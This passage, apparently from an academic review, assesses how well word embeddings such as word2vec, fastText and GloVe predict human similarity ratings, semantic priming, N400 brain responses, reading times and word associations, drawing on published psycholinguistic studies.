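CBOW performed best on all three sets. The count models' averages were low partly because wide windows badly hurt their performance. But even the best count model scored well below skip-gram on related pairs (.55 against .67). Levy and Goldberg had found that the two methods performed about equally on WordSim-353. Count models seem to need carefully chosen settings to be competitive, whereas CBOW does respectably with almost any.

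The .45 correlation on SimLex-999 is a better guide to how well cosines capture likeness than the .80 on similar pairs. People originally rated the similar pairs for relatedness, and the lowest-rated pairs in that set, such as king and cabbage, are unrelated. A model can therefore rank journey and voyage above king and cabbage without distinguishing likeness from relatedness.

Even the .45 overstates how well CBOW models typically do on SimLex-999, because it comes from the model that scored highest on that test out of 150. For general use in psychology, Mandera and colleagues recommend a CBOW model trained on both corpora, with a window of six and 300 numbers per word. It scores .78 on the similar pairs and .67 on the related ones, but only .30 on SimLex-999.

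fastText performs much like the better word2vec models, as its .71 on the whole of WordSim-353 showed. For SimLex-999, Jacobs and Kinder (2018), in *Features of word similarity*, took the released English vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, in the version with letter n-grams. On the 888 noun and verb pairs, the cosines explained 22% of the variance in the ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about .47. A measure based on the number of steps between two words in WordNet's hierarchy explained 29%.

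### Opposites, companions and the width of the window

The training objective explains why cosines are an imperfect measure of similarity. *Hot* and *cold* both appear beside *water*, *weather* and *very*, so skip-gram moves their vectors towards the same context vectors. Only words that appear more often with one than the other, such as *ice*, move the two vectors apart.

In the extreme case, opposites would get identical vectors. At skip-gram's optimum, the score of a word with a context word depends only on their PMI. If *hot* and *cold* had the same PMI with every context word c, then

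(u_hot − u_cold) · v_c = 0 for every c

The context vectors point in many directions. If they span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so u_hot must equal u_cold. Real opposites don't share their contexts perfectly, but no term in the loss separates their vectors because they are opposites.

Associated words such as *car* and *petrol* get similar vectors for another reason. They often occur in the same sentence and so share neighbours. The number they share depends on the window size and the distance between the words. If two words are d places apart and the window covers k words on either side of each, their windows have 2k − d − 1 positions in common when d ≤ k, not counting the two words themselves, and 2k − d + 1 when k < d ≤ 2k.

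A wide context window gives words that occur near each other more similar embeddings, because they share more of their context. With a window of ten words on each side, two words three places apart share 16 of their 20 context positions, and two words eight places apart share 11. With a window of two, the first pair shares two of four positions and the second shares none. *Car* and *bicycle* don't need to share a sentence to get similar embeddings, because each can fill the same slot in different sentences, as in "parked the car" and "parked the bicycle". The nearest words carry much of the information about what can fill a slot, so a narrow window should favour similarity.

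The results support this only in part. In Mandera and colleagues' comparison, the best models for SimLex-999 had windows of one or two words, and the best CBOW and skip-gram models for related pairs had windows of nine and seven. But the best CBOW model for the similar pairs had a window of six, and width made little difference to CBOW beyond the narrowest windows. When Hill and colleagues cut skip-gram's window from ten words to two, its SimLex-999 score hardly improved, and LSA did slightly better with the wider window. A narrow window helped with verbs and adjectives, but not clearly with nouns.

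Hill and colleagues also tested a version of skip-gram that takes a word's context from its grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its object, instead of from all nearby words. It predicted similarity ratings better than ordinary skip-gram trained on the same text, and the advantage was largest for strongly associated pairs. fastText doesn't use grammatical links. It takes context from a window of one to five words, so its vectors mix similarity and relatedness.

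Two word pairs from Jacobs and Kinder show how fastText vectors mix similarity with relatedness. They express each cosine as a standard score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all 888 pairs. With fastText, *car* and *bicycle* score 0.35 and *car* and *factory* score −0.3. With the WordNet measure, the scores are 0.61 and −1.1. Both measures rank the more similar pair higher, but the gap is 1.71 for WordNet and only 0.65 for fastText. WordNet's hierarchy puts *car* two steps from *bicycle* and seven from *factory*, while fastText learns from ordinary text, where cars and factories often appear together in writing about car manufacturing.

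A researcher can shift the balance after training by keeping the context vectors, which most people throw away. Adding each word's two vectors gives this dot product for words a and b:

(u_a + v_a) · (u_b + v_b) = u_a · u_b + v_a · v_b + u_a · v_b + v_a · u_b

The first two terms are high when the words can replace each other. The last two are the scores from training, s(a, b) and s(b, a), which are high when the words occur near each other. GloVe adds its two sets of vectors this way by default.

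### Which relations the vectors detect

Relatedness covers many kinds of connection, and a single score doesn't show which of them the vectors capture. Brown, Yee and colleagues, in *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range…*, therefore used 19 sets of ratings, most of which covered one kind of relation each. They compared eight types of model: positive PMI, GloVe, and three versions each of CBOW and skip-gram (using the word vectors, the context vectors or the mean of the two). With 12 combinations of settings for each type, they had 96 models, all trained on the same 1.9 billion words of Wikipedia and subtitles.

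Similarity between nouns was the easiest relation to predict. Correlations with human ratings approached .75 on the similar pairs of WordSim-353 and .5 on the nouns of SimLex-999. They also approached .75 when people rated how similarly two things are used, as with *bed* and *cot*. But things with similar uses tend to be alike in other ways too, so this result doesn't show that the vectors capture use specifically.

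Similarity in colour and shape was much harder to predict. Raters judged a puck and a spider likely to be the same colour, and a softball and a grapefruit can have the same shape but little else in common. Most models did slightly better than chance on such pairs, and the best correlations for shape were between .20 and .25. People asked about colour can ignore everything else about a puck and a spider, but the cosine between the two word vectors is the same whichever property is being rated.

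The models also did poorly on similarity between verbs. The scores of a skip-gram model that was among the best overall correlated with human ratings at only .30 on the SimLex-999 verbs and .35 on a larger set of about 3,500 verb pairs. Verbs like *make* and *take* are part of the problem, because they mean very little in phrases such as "make a comment". Without *do*, *get*, *give*, *have*, *make* and *take*, the correlations rose to .39 and .37.

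Brown and colleagues excluded opposites from these verb scores because, they say, the SimLex-999 instructions told raters to give opposites low scores, and word vectors can't be given that instruction. But the instructions that Hill and colleagues printed don't mention opposites. They asked raters to think about how close two words are to being synonyms, and raters gave *smart* and *dumb* a low score on that basis. The vectors' failure with opposites is therefore hard to attribute to an unusual instruction in one experiment.

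Word vectors did better at linking verbs to the people, tools and places that go with them, such as *arrest* with *cop*, *stir* with *spoon* and *sleep* with *bedroom*. GloVe and positive PMI predicted these ratings about as well as they predicted similarity between the SimLex-999 nouns. The ten best models for relatedness and events were all GloVe models, while skip-gram was strongest on similarity. GloVe beat the other methods at every window width, although Brown and colleagues had expected wide windows to matter most for events. Adding the context vectors also helped CBOW and skip-gram with links between the parts of an event, as expected from the equation above.

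For pairs of nouns, the models could match events and places with people or animals, such as *trial* with *defendant* or *barn* with *cow*, but they were poor at matching events and places with things. For example, raters thought food very likely at a birthday party, but *birthday* and *food* had a low cosine. Most birthdays involve food, but very little eating happens at birthdays, and the raters judged only the first probability. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this difference. It tends to be high only when each word strongly implies the other, as *cemetery* and *gravestone* do.

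Predictions for pairs involving things are weak partly because most ratings of events and places paired with things were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation for any model to predict.

### Likeness within one category

A high correlation on nouns can come largely from telling categories apart. *Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure* estimates the similarity of 210 word pairs from people's recall of word lists rather than from ratings. In one version of the experiment, word2vec cosines correlated .80 with these estimates over all pairs, but .34 among the 60 pairs from the same category and −.13 among the other 150. Most of the .80 must therefore come from the difference between the two groups of pairs.

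Richie and colleagues collected ratings that remove this advantage. Their 365 raters compared words only within a category, such as birds or clothing, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings cover 2,418 pairs in eight categories, with about 30 ratings per pair. *Coat* and *jacket* averaged 6.4, *coat* and *gloves* 3.3, and *hat* and *overalls* 1.5. In *Comparing in context* (2022), Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues tested several sets of vectors on these ratings. The table gives word2vec's correlations in five categories, first for the plain cosine and then for a version fitted to people's ratings in each category.

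| Category | Pairs | Plain cosine | Fitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 435 | .21 | .29 |
| Clothing | 406 | .42 | .53 |
| Professions | 378 | .57 | .64 |
| Sports | 378 | .42 | .53 |
| Vehicles | 231 | .72 | .74 |

The categories differ so much that an experimenter could reasonably use cosines to choose vehicles of graded similarity, but cosines would be nearly useless for choosing birds.

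The fitted version changes how the program compares the vectors and leaves the vectors themselves alone. An ordinary dot product counts every dimension equally. Richie and Bhatia, who first tried fitting on these ratings, gave each dimension a weight of its own:

Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two words' values on dimension i, and wᵢ is the weight learned from the ratings. Apallius de Vos and colleagues multiply both vectors by a learned matrix, B, before taking the cosine, so every dimension of one word can interact with every dimension of the other. For 300-dimensional vectors, B has 90,000 entries, far more than the few hundred rated pairs in a category.

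To guard against overfitting, they tested each B on pairs that they had kept out of its training. This only partly guards against it, because the clothing set contains every pairing of 29 words. Nearly every word in a test pair had therefore already appeared in training pairs, and B could have been fitted to individual words such as *coat*. Weights fitted to one category also transfer poorly to others. This may be because people attend to different features when they compare birds than when they compare clothes, but weights partly fitted to individual words would also transfer poorly.

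Typicality, or how good an example of its category a thing seems to be, is another test of fine distinctions inside a category. Most people, for instance, find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. *Can prediction-based distributional semantic models predict typicality?* (2019) reports seven experiments on predicting typicality judgments in Dutch and English, for categories such as birds, fruit and vehicles. Prediction-based vectors did only modestly well, and worse than an older count model. CBOW's clear lead over count models on Mandera and colleagues' ratings therefore doesn't extend to every judgment about meaning.

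### Objections to the benchmarks

Averaging 13 raters' scores already gives WordSim-353 a reliability of about .95, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The small number of raters, a common complaint about the rating sets, therefore matters less here than it seems. Adding raters would barely raise the reliability and wouldn't help with the ambiguous instructions, which affect everyone's scores.

The mixture of relations is a more serious problem, and Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to address it. Brown and colleagues question whether a model should be penalized at all for detecting association. They want vectors for models of how people understand sentences, where the link between *arrest* and *cop* matters as much as the similarity between *cop* and *sheriff*, so they consider sensitivity to several relations "a feature, rather than a bug". That is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't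 help an experimenter who needs word pairs that are similar but not associated.

Jacobs and Kinder suspect that ratings also reflect spelling, sound and emotional tone. They added 13 such features to six WordNet measures and predicted the ratings of pairs held out from training. The variance explained rose from 31% to 49% with a method based on decision trees, but fell from 33% to 32% with ordinary linear regression. They had also used all the pairs, including those they later held out, to choose their methods' settings. The large gain with one method is therefore weak evidence that people's similarity ratings depend on these other features.

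In *FAST*, Evert and Lapesa (2021) object that researchers tune their models to small test sets. They cite a team that tried a wide range of settings and got a perfect score on the 80 synonym questions Landauer and Dumais had used. Hill and colleagues chose 200-dimensional skip-gram vectors because that length scored best on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, then reported results on the same sets. The best score among 150 models will be partly due to luck, even though a plain cosine has no weights fitted to the ratings and so can't memorise individual pairs.

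Brown and colleagues ranked 84 models by their performance over all 19 sets of ratings, and the overall score didn't fall noticeably until about the 40th model. This suggests that the choice of settings matters less in practice than it might seem. A psychologist who used one of the better models to choose word pairs has little reason to repeat the work with the top-ranked one.

Evert and Lapesa also warn that a model may merely learn to recognise random pairings, which is the weakness of the similar pairs in WordSim-353. To prevent this, they draw test items from large collections of free associations and match the wrong answers to the right ones in word frequency. *Evaluation by Association* (Vulić, Kiela and Korhonen, 2017) and *SWOW-8500* (Thawani, Srivastava and Singh, 2019) also favour association data over hand-made rating sets. Such data are plentiful, and people produce them without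 interpreting a scale. But associations mix similarity with other kinds of connection, so they can't replace SimLex-999 as a test of similarity.

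## Predicting how fast people recognise and read words

Cosines predict how quickly people respond in a lexical decision task, but the effect is small, and researchers have to separate it from everything else that makes a word quick or slow to recognise. People answer in little more than half a second and never have to consider how the words are related, whereas they have time to think when they rate two words. The effect therefore shows that cosines capture something that matters outside deliberate judgment.

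### A cosine among other predictors

People recognise common words faster than rare ones. A word's length also matters, as does its number of spelling neighbours, the words that differ from it by one letter (*cat* has *car*, *cut* and *hat*, among others). Researchers therefore put the cosine into a regression beside these properties:

time = b₀ + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × length + b₃ × neighbours + b₄ × cosine

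The program finds the weights b that bring the predicted times as close as possible to the real ones. A negative b₄ means people respond faster to a target when its vector is close to that of the prime. To see what the cosine contributes, researchers fit the equation with and without it and compare the variance explained.

Mandera and colleagues did this with the Semantic Priming Project. Each target followed four different primes. Two were related to the target, one more strongly associated with it than the other, and two were unrelated words of similar length and frequency. Of the 6,644 pairs, 5,734 had values on every measure. Mandera and colleagues standardised each response time within each participant's session, so that slow and fast people counted equally, then averaged the scores for each pair. Their equation included the frequency, length and neighbours of both words. The table gives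 the percentage of variance explained, using their best model of each type and a widely used set of LSA vectors.

| Measure of closeness | Lexical decision | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 31.2 |
| LSA, 11 million words | 43.9 | 32.7 |
| Best count model | 45.7 | 33.2 |
| Best CBOW model | 45.5 | 33.2 |
| Best skip-gram model | 44.6 | 33.2 |

In lexical decision, the best cosine explained 6.8 percentage points more of the variance in response time than the other properties did alone. This is about 11% of the variance those properties left unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of .33 between cosine and response time with the other properties held constant.

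The models differed much less than they had on similarity ratings. CBOW's clear lead over count models disappeared, and even the old LSA vectors came within two points of the best. A statistical comparison favoured the best count model over the best CBOW model by 521 to 1, but the count model had that advantage at only one window width. Both types averaged 44.5%. None of these models was fastText, but fastText trains its vectors in much the same way as CBOW and skip-gram.

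Half of the primes were unrelated to their targets, so much of the 6.8 points that cosines added could come from separating related pairs from unrelated ones. Mandera and colleagues also analysed 2,904 pairs that all came from free association norms. For these pairs, the best count model added 3.4 points and the best CBOW model 3.0, about as much as association strength added. This suggests that cosines capture some differences among related pairs. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the paper gives the same baselines, 38.9% and 31.2%, for this half of the data as for the whole, which may be an error.

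### Mixed results from smaller experiments

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether cosines could predict differences in priming among related pairs. In 2008 Hutchison and colleagues analysed 300 pairs and found that LSA cosines were higher for related than for unrelated pairs, but did not predict which related pairs would show more priming.

Mandera and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The regression also included association strength, which overlaps with LSA and may have accounted for variance that LSA would otherwise have explained. The LSA vectors may have been poor. The researchers had also predicted priming effects, which are usually much noisier than response times. This last explanation may not apply, because *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* cites a reliability of .66 for standardised lexical decision effects in the 2008 study. That is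 high for priming, so the competing predictors or the poor vectors seem more likely explanations.

Most such studies start with pairs already known to produce priming and compute the cosines afterwards. They can show that priming comes with high cosines, but not that a high cosine is enough to produce priming. Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016), in *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities*, selected their pairs by cosine instead. They took 200 German nouns as targets, divided the range of cosines into ten bands, and assigned 20 targets to each band. For each target, a program then drew a prime at random from the nouns whose cosine with it fell in the right band, so the experimenters could not favour pairs that seemed likely to produce priming.

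They ran the experiment twice, choosing primes by LSA cosines for one group of 44 people and by the cosines of a HAL-type count model for another group of 43. In the first experiment, the HAL cosines of the word pairs significantly predicted response times but the LSA cosines did not. In the second experiment, both did. In the combined data, an increase in cosine from 0 to 1 shortened responses by 3.8% for HAL and 2.8% for LSA. For a 600-millisecond response, that is 23 milliseconds for HAL and 17 for LSA.

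Günther and colleagues conclude that HAL predicts priming better than LSA. But the two sets of cosines correlated at .91 and fitted the combined data almost equally well, so the experiments barely distinguished them. The amount of text made a clearer difference. The new vectors were built from 880 million words. Cosines from the researchers' earlier space, built from 5 million words of blogs, did not significantly predict the combined data.

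### Response times are easier to predict than priming

Explaining 45% of the variance in response times sounds like a great success, but word frequency, length and spelling account for most of it. The size of each pair's priming effect is a more direct test of the vectors, but a less reliable measurement. Suppose that the times after related primes and the times after unrelated primes are equally variable, that each has reliability r, and that the two correlate at c across targets. The reliability of their difference is then

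(r − c) / (1 − c)

The correlation c between the two response times is usually high because both are for the same target word. If the response times have a reliability r of .80 and c is .70, the difference between them, which is the priming effect, has a reliability of only .33. A perfect predictor should then correlate at .89 with the response times but at .58 with the priming effects.

The obvious remedy is to test more participants. In *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages*, Erin Buchanan and colleagues analysed results from 25,163 people in 19 languages, with the same 1,000 target words translated into each. The study was a registered report, so a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data.

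Participants judged about 800 strings of letters in a session, half of them real words. They responded to both the prime and the target, so nothing on the screen marked the two as a pair. Once at least 50 people had judged a word and its average response time was precise enough, the program showed that word less often and others more often.

On average, people responded about 31 milliseconds (0.12 standard deviations) faster after related primes. The average effect was positive in all 19 languages and ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations. Buchanan and colleagues regard this consistency as a sign of a general cognitive mechanism, since the languages differ so much in script and grammar.

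The reliability of the effects for individual word pairs averaged .56 across languages, which is high enough to test predictors properly and far above the .04 in Heyman and colleagues' experiment. Buchanan and colleagues estimate from the trend across languages that a reliability of .80 would require about 557 people for each pair in each condition.

Individual people's priming effects had a reliability of only .08, so someone with a large effect in one half of the session was hardly more likely than anyone else to have a large one in the other half. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability to .80 would take about 46 times as many trials per person, or roughly 14 hours of testing, given the median session of 18 minutes. Researchers can therefore use these data to test whether vectors predict which pairs produce more priming in general, but not whether they describe one person's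 vocabulary better than another's.

### Subtitle fastText on 935 word pairs

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models*, Rojewska (2026) tested fastText on the English and Polish parts of these data. The thesis uses the 935 targets with complete data in both languages. Each target had one related and one unrelated prime, so Rojewska correlated the difference between the two cosines with the difference between the two response times.

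The fastText vectors came from film and television subtitles. Rojewska compared them with two OpenAI embedding models and with GPT-4o-mini, a chat model. GPT-4o-mini gave each word pair two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how strongly the first word brings the second to mind and one for how many features the two share. The table gives the correlations with the priming effects.

| Predictor | English | Polish |
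|---|---|---|
| fastText, subtitles | .286 | .127 |
| OpenAI, larger model | .216 | .060 |
| OpenAI, smaller model | .162 | .023 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shared features | .076 | .025 |
| GPT-4o-mini, association | .055 | −.002 |

fastText was the best predictor in both languages and the only one whose correlation was significant in Polish. In English, a regression with word frequency and length explained 4.2% of the variance in priming, and adding fastText raised this to 11.4%. When the regression had to predict pairs it had not been fitted to, it still explained 10.8%. In Polish, fastText added only 1.4 points to a baseline of 3.4%.

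Two runs of the GPT-4o-mini ratings agreed almost perfectly, and the ratings correlated with all three sets of cosines, so they were not random. Rojewska suggests that the ratings reflect considered judgments of meaning, whereas priming is fast and automatic. But GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, and Rojewska tried only one prompt for each rating, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

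Noise in the priming effects lowers all these correlations. With a reliability of .56, the standard correction gives

.286 / √.56 = .38

But .56 is the average reliability over all the languages, and the English data are more reliable. Rojewska uses .719 for English, which gives a corrected correlation of .286/√.719 = .34. Buchanan and colleagues mention a figure of .56 for English in one comparison, but this is probably the raw correlation between two halves of the data. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to 2 × .56/1.56 = .72, which agrees with Rojewska's figure. The better estimate for English is therefore .34, which still leaves almost nine tenths of the reliable differences between pairs unexplained.

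The corrected correlation for Polish, with a reliability of .524, is .175, so the gap between the languages remains after correction. Rojewska suggests that the many inflected forms of Polish words may make their vectors less precise, and that translating the word pairs may have weakened some associations.

The priming effects for the same targets in English and Polish correlated at only .228, or about .37 after correcting for noise in both languages' data. So even knowing exactly how much priming each pair produces in English would only modestly help predict the Polish effects. This may be partly because some translated targets had different primes.

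### The effect of choosing pairs by their cosines

Buchanan and colleagues chose their related pairs with fastText. For each of the 10,000 most frequent content words in a language, they listed the five words with the highest cosines to it, and they built the final set from pairs that recurred across languages. They then shuffled the primes to make unrelated pairs, aiming for cosines below .15. Choosing the pairs this way could have biased the comparison between fastText and the alternatives in either direction.

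Selecting pairs for high cosines would normally handicap fastText. A predictor needs variation to show what it can do, and this procedure removed most pairs with middling or low cosines. The same selection narrowed the range of the OpenAI cosines less, because they correlated only .33 and .42 with those of fastText. If r is the correlation in the selected pairs, and u is the number of times wider the spread of the predictor would be without selection, the expected correlation without selection is

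ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter throughout. If the spread were 1.5 times as wide, fastText's correlation of .286 would become .41. The true value of u is unknown. The handicap may be mild, because some words have much closer neighbours than others, and cosines for the English related pairs still ranged from .22 to .90.

The unrelated pairs gave fastText an advantage. The researchers had kept the fastText cosines of these pairs low, so they varied little (standard deviation .031). The same pairs' cosines varied more in the larger OpenAI model (.050) and the smaller one (.063). Rojewska subtracted the unrelated pairs' cosines from those of the related pairs, so any irrelevant variation in them added noise to the predictor.

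Rojewska's figures allow an estimate of how much this mattered. If the cosines of related and unrelated pairs vary independently, the unrelated pairs supply 7% of the variance in the fastText predictor, 20% for the larger OpenAI model and 24% for the smaller one. The OpenAI models would be most disadvantaged if all of this variance were noise. In that case, removing it would raise the English correlations to about .30 for fastText, .24 for the larger OpenAI model and .19 for the smaller one.

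The models keep the same order after the adjustment, so the choice of unrelated pairs does not explain why fastText came first. The choice of related pairs probably worked against it. But its lead over the larger OpenAI model is uncertain. If the two models were equally good, a difference as large as .286 against .216 would have a probability of about .04, according to a standard test for two correlations measured on the same items. The adjustment reduces the difference from .070 to .055, which chance could more easily produce.

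The selection also let in few pairs that people find closely related but fastText places far apart, so the dataset largely hides this kind of failure. The correlation of .286 therefore measures how well fastText ranks pairs it places close together. An experimenter who draws pairs from another source, such as association norms, cannot assume the same result.

Cosines also aren't comparable across fastText models. The Japanese model gave the related pairs an average cosine of .80, compared with .55 in English, and Buchanan and colleagues considered the Japanese values improbable. The Serbian and Chinese models had the same problem. People still showed priming in these languages, but a fixed cutoff such as .15 for "unrelated" pairs wasn't useful there.

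### From word pairs to sentences

Priming experiments present words one after another, outside any sentence. In ordinary reading, the rest of the sentence can outweigh the effect of the relation between two words. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on this by Coulson and colleagues. The experiment measured the N400, a negative voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is harder to process in its context.

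When people saw *tin* and then *aluminum* outside a sentence, the second word produced a much smaller N400 than an unrelated word did. Coulson and colleagues then put both words into a sentence about someone dropping a tin can into a garbage disposal, where *aluminum* made no sense. *Tin* still reduced the N400, but only slightly, and whether the second word fitted the sentence had a far larger effect.

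To apply word vectors to a sentence, researchers often average the vectors of the words read so far and take the cosine between that average and the next word:

closeness to context = cos(u_next, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n)

Michaelov and colleagues tested this measure with GloVe and with fastText vectors trained on Common Crawl without letter n-grams. They recorded the brain responses of 50 students to 125 sentence openings, each with four possible endings. For example, "On his vacation, he got some much needed" ended with *rest*, *relaxation*, *sun* or *airlines*.

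Words that are close in meaning to their context are often also easy to predict. The researchers measured predictability in two ways. Cloze probability is the share of people who supply the word when asked to finish the sentence. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a language model, here GPT-3, assigns to the word in that context. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3.

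The table shows how much each measure improved a statistical model of the N400 that already included word frequency and spelling neighbours, as a chi-squared statistic. For a single added measure, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests.

| Measure | On its own | Added to cloze probability | Added to GPT-3 surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe closeness to context | 30.6 | 21.0 | 0.4 |
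| fastText closeness to context | 49.1 | 31.6 | 0.4 |
| Human ratings of plausibility | 114.5 | | 1.9 |
| Cloze probability | 31.6 | | |
| GPT-3 surprisal | 126.6 | | |

fastText predicted the N400 better than cloze probability did, and it added a good deal when the two were combined. A researcher who had stopped there would have concluded that the brain responds to closeness of meaning as well as to predictability. With GPT-3 surprisal in the model, fastText added nothing.

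Cloze probability distinguishes poorly between unlikely words. It was zero for *airlines* and close to zero for *sun*, although *sun* is a sensible ending. GPT-3 gives such words different probabilities, and fastText seems to have been compensating for the differences that cloze probability missed.

An ending's similarity to the expected word may still have a small effect beyond surprisal. *Relaxation* and *sun* are about equally unlikely endings by cloze probability, but *relaxation* produces a smaller N400, apparently because it resembles the expected word *rest*. Michaelov and colleagues therefore computed the fastText cosine between each ending and the most expected one. Adding it to surprisal improved the fit by 4.3, which was significant before correction for the number of tests (p = .039) but not after (p = .175).

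Michaelov and colleagues conclude that prediction alone may explain the N400. This is the simplest reading of their results, but the results do not rule out a role for similarity in meaning. GPT-3 learned its probabilities from text in which related words occur in similar contexts, so its surprisal already reflects much of what the cosine similarity between word embeddings measures.

They also point to a case that prediction may not explain. In "For breakfast the eggs would only eat", the last word is absurd, yet its N400 is not significantly larger than in "For breakfast the boys would only eat". *Eat* is close in meaning to *breakfast* and *eggs*, and an average of word vectors does not represent who is eating whom. They left open whether recent language models would give *eat* a surprisal as low as its N400 suggests.

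### Reading at one's own pace

Experiments with carefully built sentences may exaggerate effects that hardly matter in normal text. Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) used ordinary Dutch texts of about 600 words in *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings*. Their 56 participants pressed a key to reveal each new word while electrodes recorded their brain activity, so the researchers could measure both a reading time and an N400 for every word.

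The study compares ten ways of measuring how close a word is to its context. Eight use static word2vec vectors, and differ in how much of the preceding text they include and whether they leave out words such as *the* and *of*. Two of these eight give nearby words more weight, halving a word's influence with every four words of distance. The remaining two measures use a sentence embedding, a single vector that a language model produces for a whole passage.

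Østergaard and colleagues entered each measure into a regression together with the word's log probability, averaged over four GPT models. Only the sentence embeddings, and none of the eight word2vec measures, reliably improved predictions of both reading times and the N400 beyond log probability alone. The study did not test fastText, but averaging fastText vectors also discards word order.

The positive result for sentence embeddings seems to conflict with Michaelov and colleagues, who found that closeness explained nothing beyond predictability. The two studies used different texts, languages and vectors, so several explanations are possible. One is that an apparent effect of closeness can come from predictability that the chosen measure missed, as happened with cloze probability. If the four GPT models predict Dutch less well than GPT-3 predicts English, some of the sentence embeddings'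 contribution may be due to predictability those models failed to capture.

Researchers need a good measure of word predictability in a reading experiment before they can interpret a fastText cosine. Without one, the cosine may predict readers' responses quite well only because it correlates with predictability.

### Spreading activation

None of these regressions explains how a related prime speeds up a response. In the best-known explanation, spreading activation, reading *cat* partly activates related words such as *dog*, which then take less time to recognise. There are at least two other possibilities. People may consciously guess which words are coming, or they may notice, after seeing the target, that it is related to the prime and take this as a sign that it is a real word.

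Reading aloud helps separate these explanations, because noticing a relation afterwards can help people decide that *dog* is a word but not pronounce it. In Mandera and colleagues' analysis, the best cosine added 6.8 points to the variance explained in lexical decision but only 2.0 in reading aloud. Some of what cosines predict in lexical decision may therefore be a by-product of the task. The comparison is inconclusive because reading aloud may also depend less on meaning in general.

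Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg (2026), in *Integrating Language Model Embeddings into the ACT-R Cognitive Modeling Framework*, put cosines inside a model of spreading activation. ACT-R is a long-established computer model of human thought in which every item in memory has a level of activation. In simplified form, its standard equations for a target word are

activation = B + W × S

retrieval time = F × e^(−activation)

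B is the target's resting activation, which is higher for frequent words. S is the strength of the link from the prime, W is the weight given to the prime, and F is a constant that sets the time scale. Modellers used to enter the link strengths by hand, which is impractical for thousands of words. Meghdadi and colleagues replaced these hand-set values with cosines from word2vec and from BERT, a contextual model.

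In these equations, the time saved by a related prime is F × e^(−B) × (1 − e^(−W × S)), which is larger when B is small. Rare words should therefore gain more from a related prime than common ones, even when the cosines are equal. A simple sum of frequency and cosine does not predict this difference. Rojewska found it in both English and Polish, although other explanations of priming can account for it.

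The version that best matched response times in the Semantic Priming Project included a penalty based on the fan effect. In memory experiments, the more things people have learned to connect with a cue, the more slowly they retrieve each one, as if the cue had to divide its activation among them. A prime with many close neighbours would likewise speed up responses to each neighbour less. The penalty also makes priming depend on which word comes first. *Animal* may speed up responses to *zebra* much less than *zebra* speeds up responses to *animal*, although their cosine is the same whichever comes first.

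The improvement from this penalty is more informative than the model's overall accuracy. Word frequency alone accounts for much of the variation in the response times that the model predicts, so a good fit does not by itself support spreading activation. Predicting the size of each pair's priming effect in Buchanan and colleagues' more reliable data would be a harder test.

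## Word association as a target and as a source of vectors

A model of spreading activation needs a strength for the link between any two words. Meghdadi and colleagues used cosines, but psychologists can also estimate link strengths by asking people which words a cue brings to mind. Small World of Words, an online project that does this in many languages, has collected 3.6 million responses to more than 12,000 English cue words from nearly 90,000 volunteers. Researchers use such responses to test vectors learned from text and to build new vectors. Vectors built from the responses predict people's ratings of word pairs considerably better than fastText does.

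### Comparing nearest neighbours with responses

In the English data, 76 of the 290 responses to the cue *stumble* were *fall*, 68 were *trip* and 16 were *upon*. A program can predict such responses by listing the words whose vectors have the highest cosines with the cue's vector. Thawani and colleagues listed as many words for each cue as it had common responses. For *newt*, the common responses were *salamander*, *lizard* and *amphibian*. One set of vectors gave *salamander*, *democrat* and *republican*, presumably because of the American politician Newt Gingrich, so it scored one hit out of three.

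Their overall score, F1, combines precision P, the share of listed words that people gave, with recall R, the share of people's words that appear on the list:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

fastText scored .233, GloVe .180, word2vec .177 and random vectors 0. Only a little over a fifth of fastText's neighbours were common responses, although the program had just 7,779 words to choose from. fastText's lead over GloVe may also come from its training text, which was about 100 times larger.

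Counting hits ignores how many people gave each response. Mandera and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions, using 70,461 pairs of cues and responses from the University of South Florida norms. For each cue they took the 30 nearest words and divided each word's similarity by the total, so that the 30 values added up to 1, like probabilities. They converted the counts of people's responses to probabilities in the same way. Relative entropy then measures how far apart the two distributions are:

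D = Σ P(i) × log₂(P(i)/Q(i))

P(i) and Q(i) are the two probabilities of word i. Identical distributions give 0, so lower is better. Some words appear in only one distribution, so Mandera and colleagues first added a small constant to every probability to avoid zeros. They repeated the test in Dutch with 1,424 cues.

| Vectors | English, average | English, best | Dutch, average | Dutch, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
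| Random | .84 | | .86 | |
| Count | .73 | .70 | .78 | .76 |
| Skip-gram | .71 | .66 | .80 | .75 |
| CBOW | .69 | .63 | .79 | .74 |

The best CBOW model came first in both languages, as it had on similarity ratings. But even in English, its score was only a quarter of the way from that of random vectors to a perfect match.

Some of the remaining distance probably comes from the conversion to probabilities rather than the vectors. A cue's 30 nearest words often have fairly similar cosines. If these ran evenly from .75 to .45, the nearest word would get a probability of about 4% and the last 2.5%. People's responses are much more concentrated, as with *fall* and *trip*. A steeper conversion might fit the responses better with the same vectors.

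### Words that accompany the cue

A word's nearest neighbours in an embedding are often words that could replace it, while people often respond to a word with others that go with it. When people were asked for things related to *house*, their answers included *door*, *family*, *roof* and *kitchen*. Its nearest neighbours in a skip-gram model were *mansion*, *farmhouse* and *cottage*.

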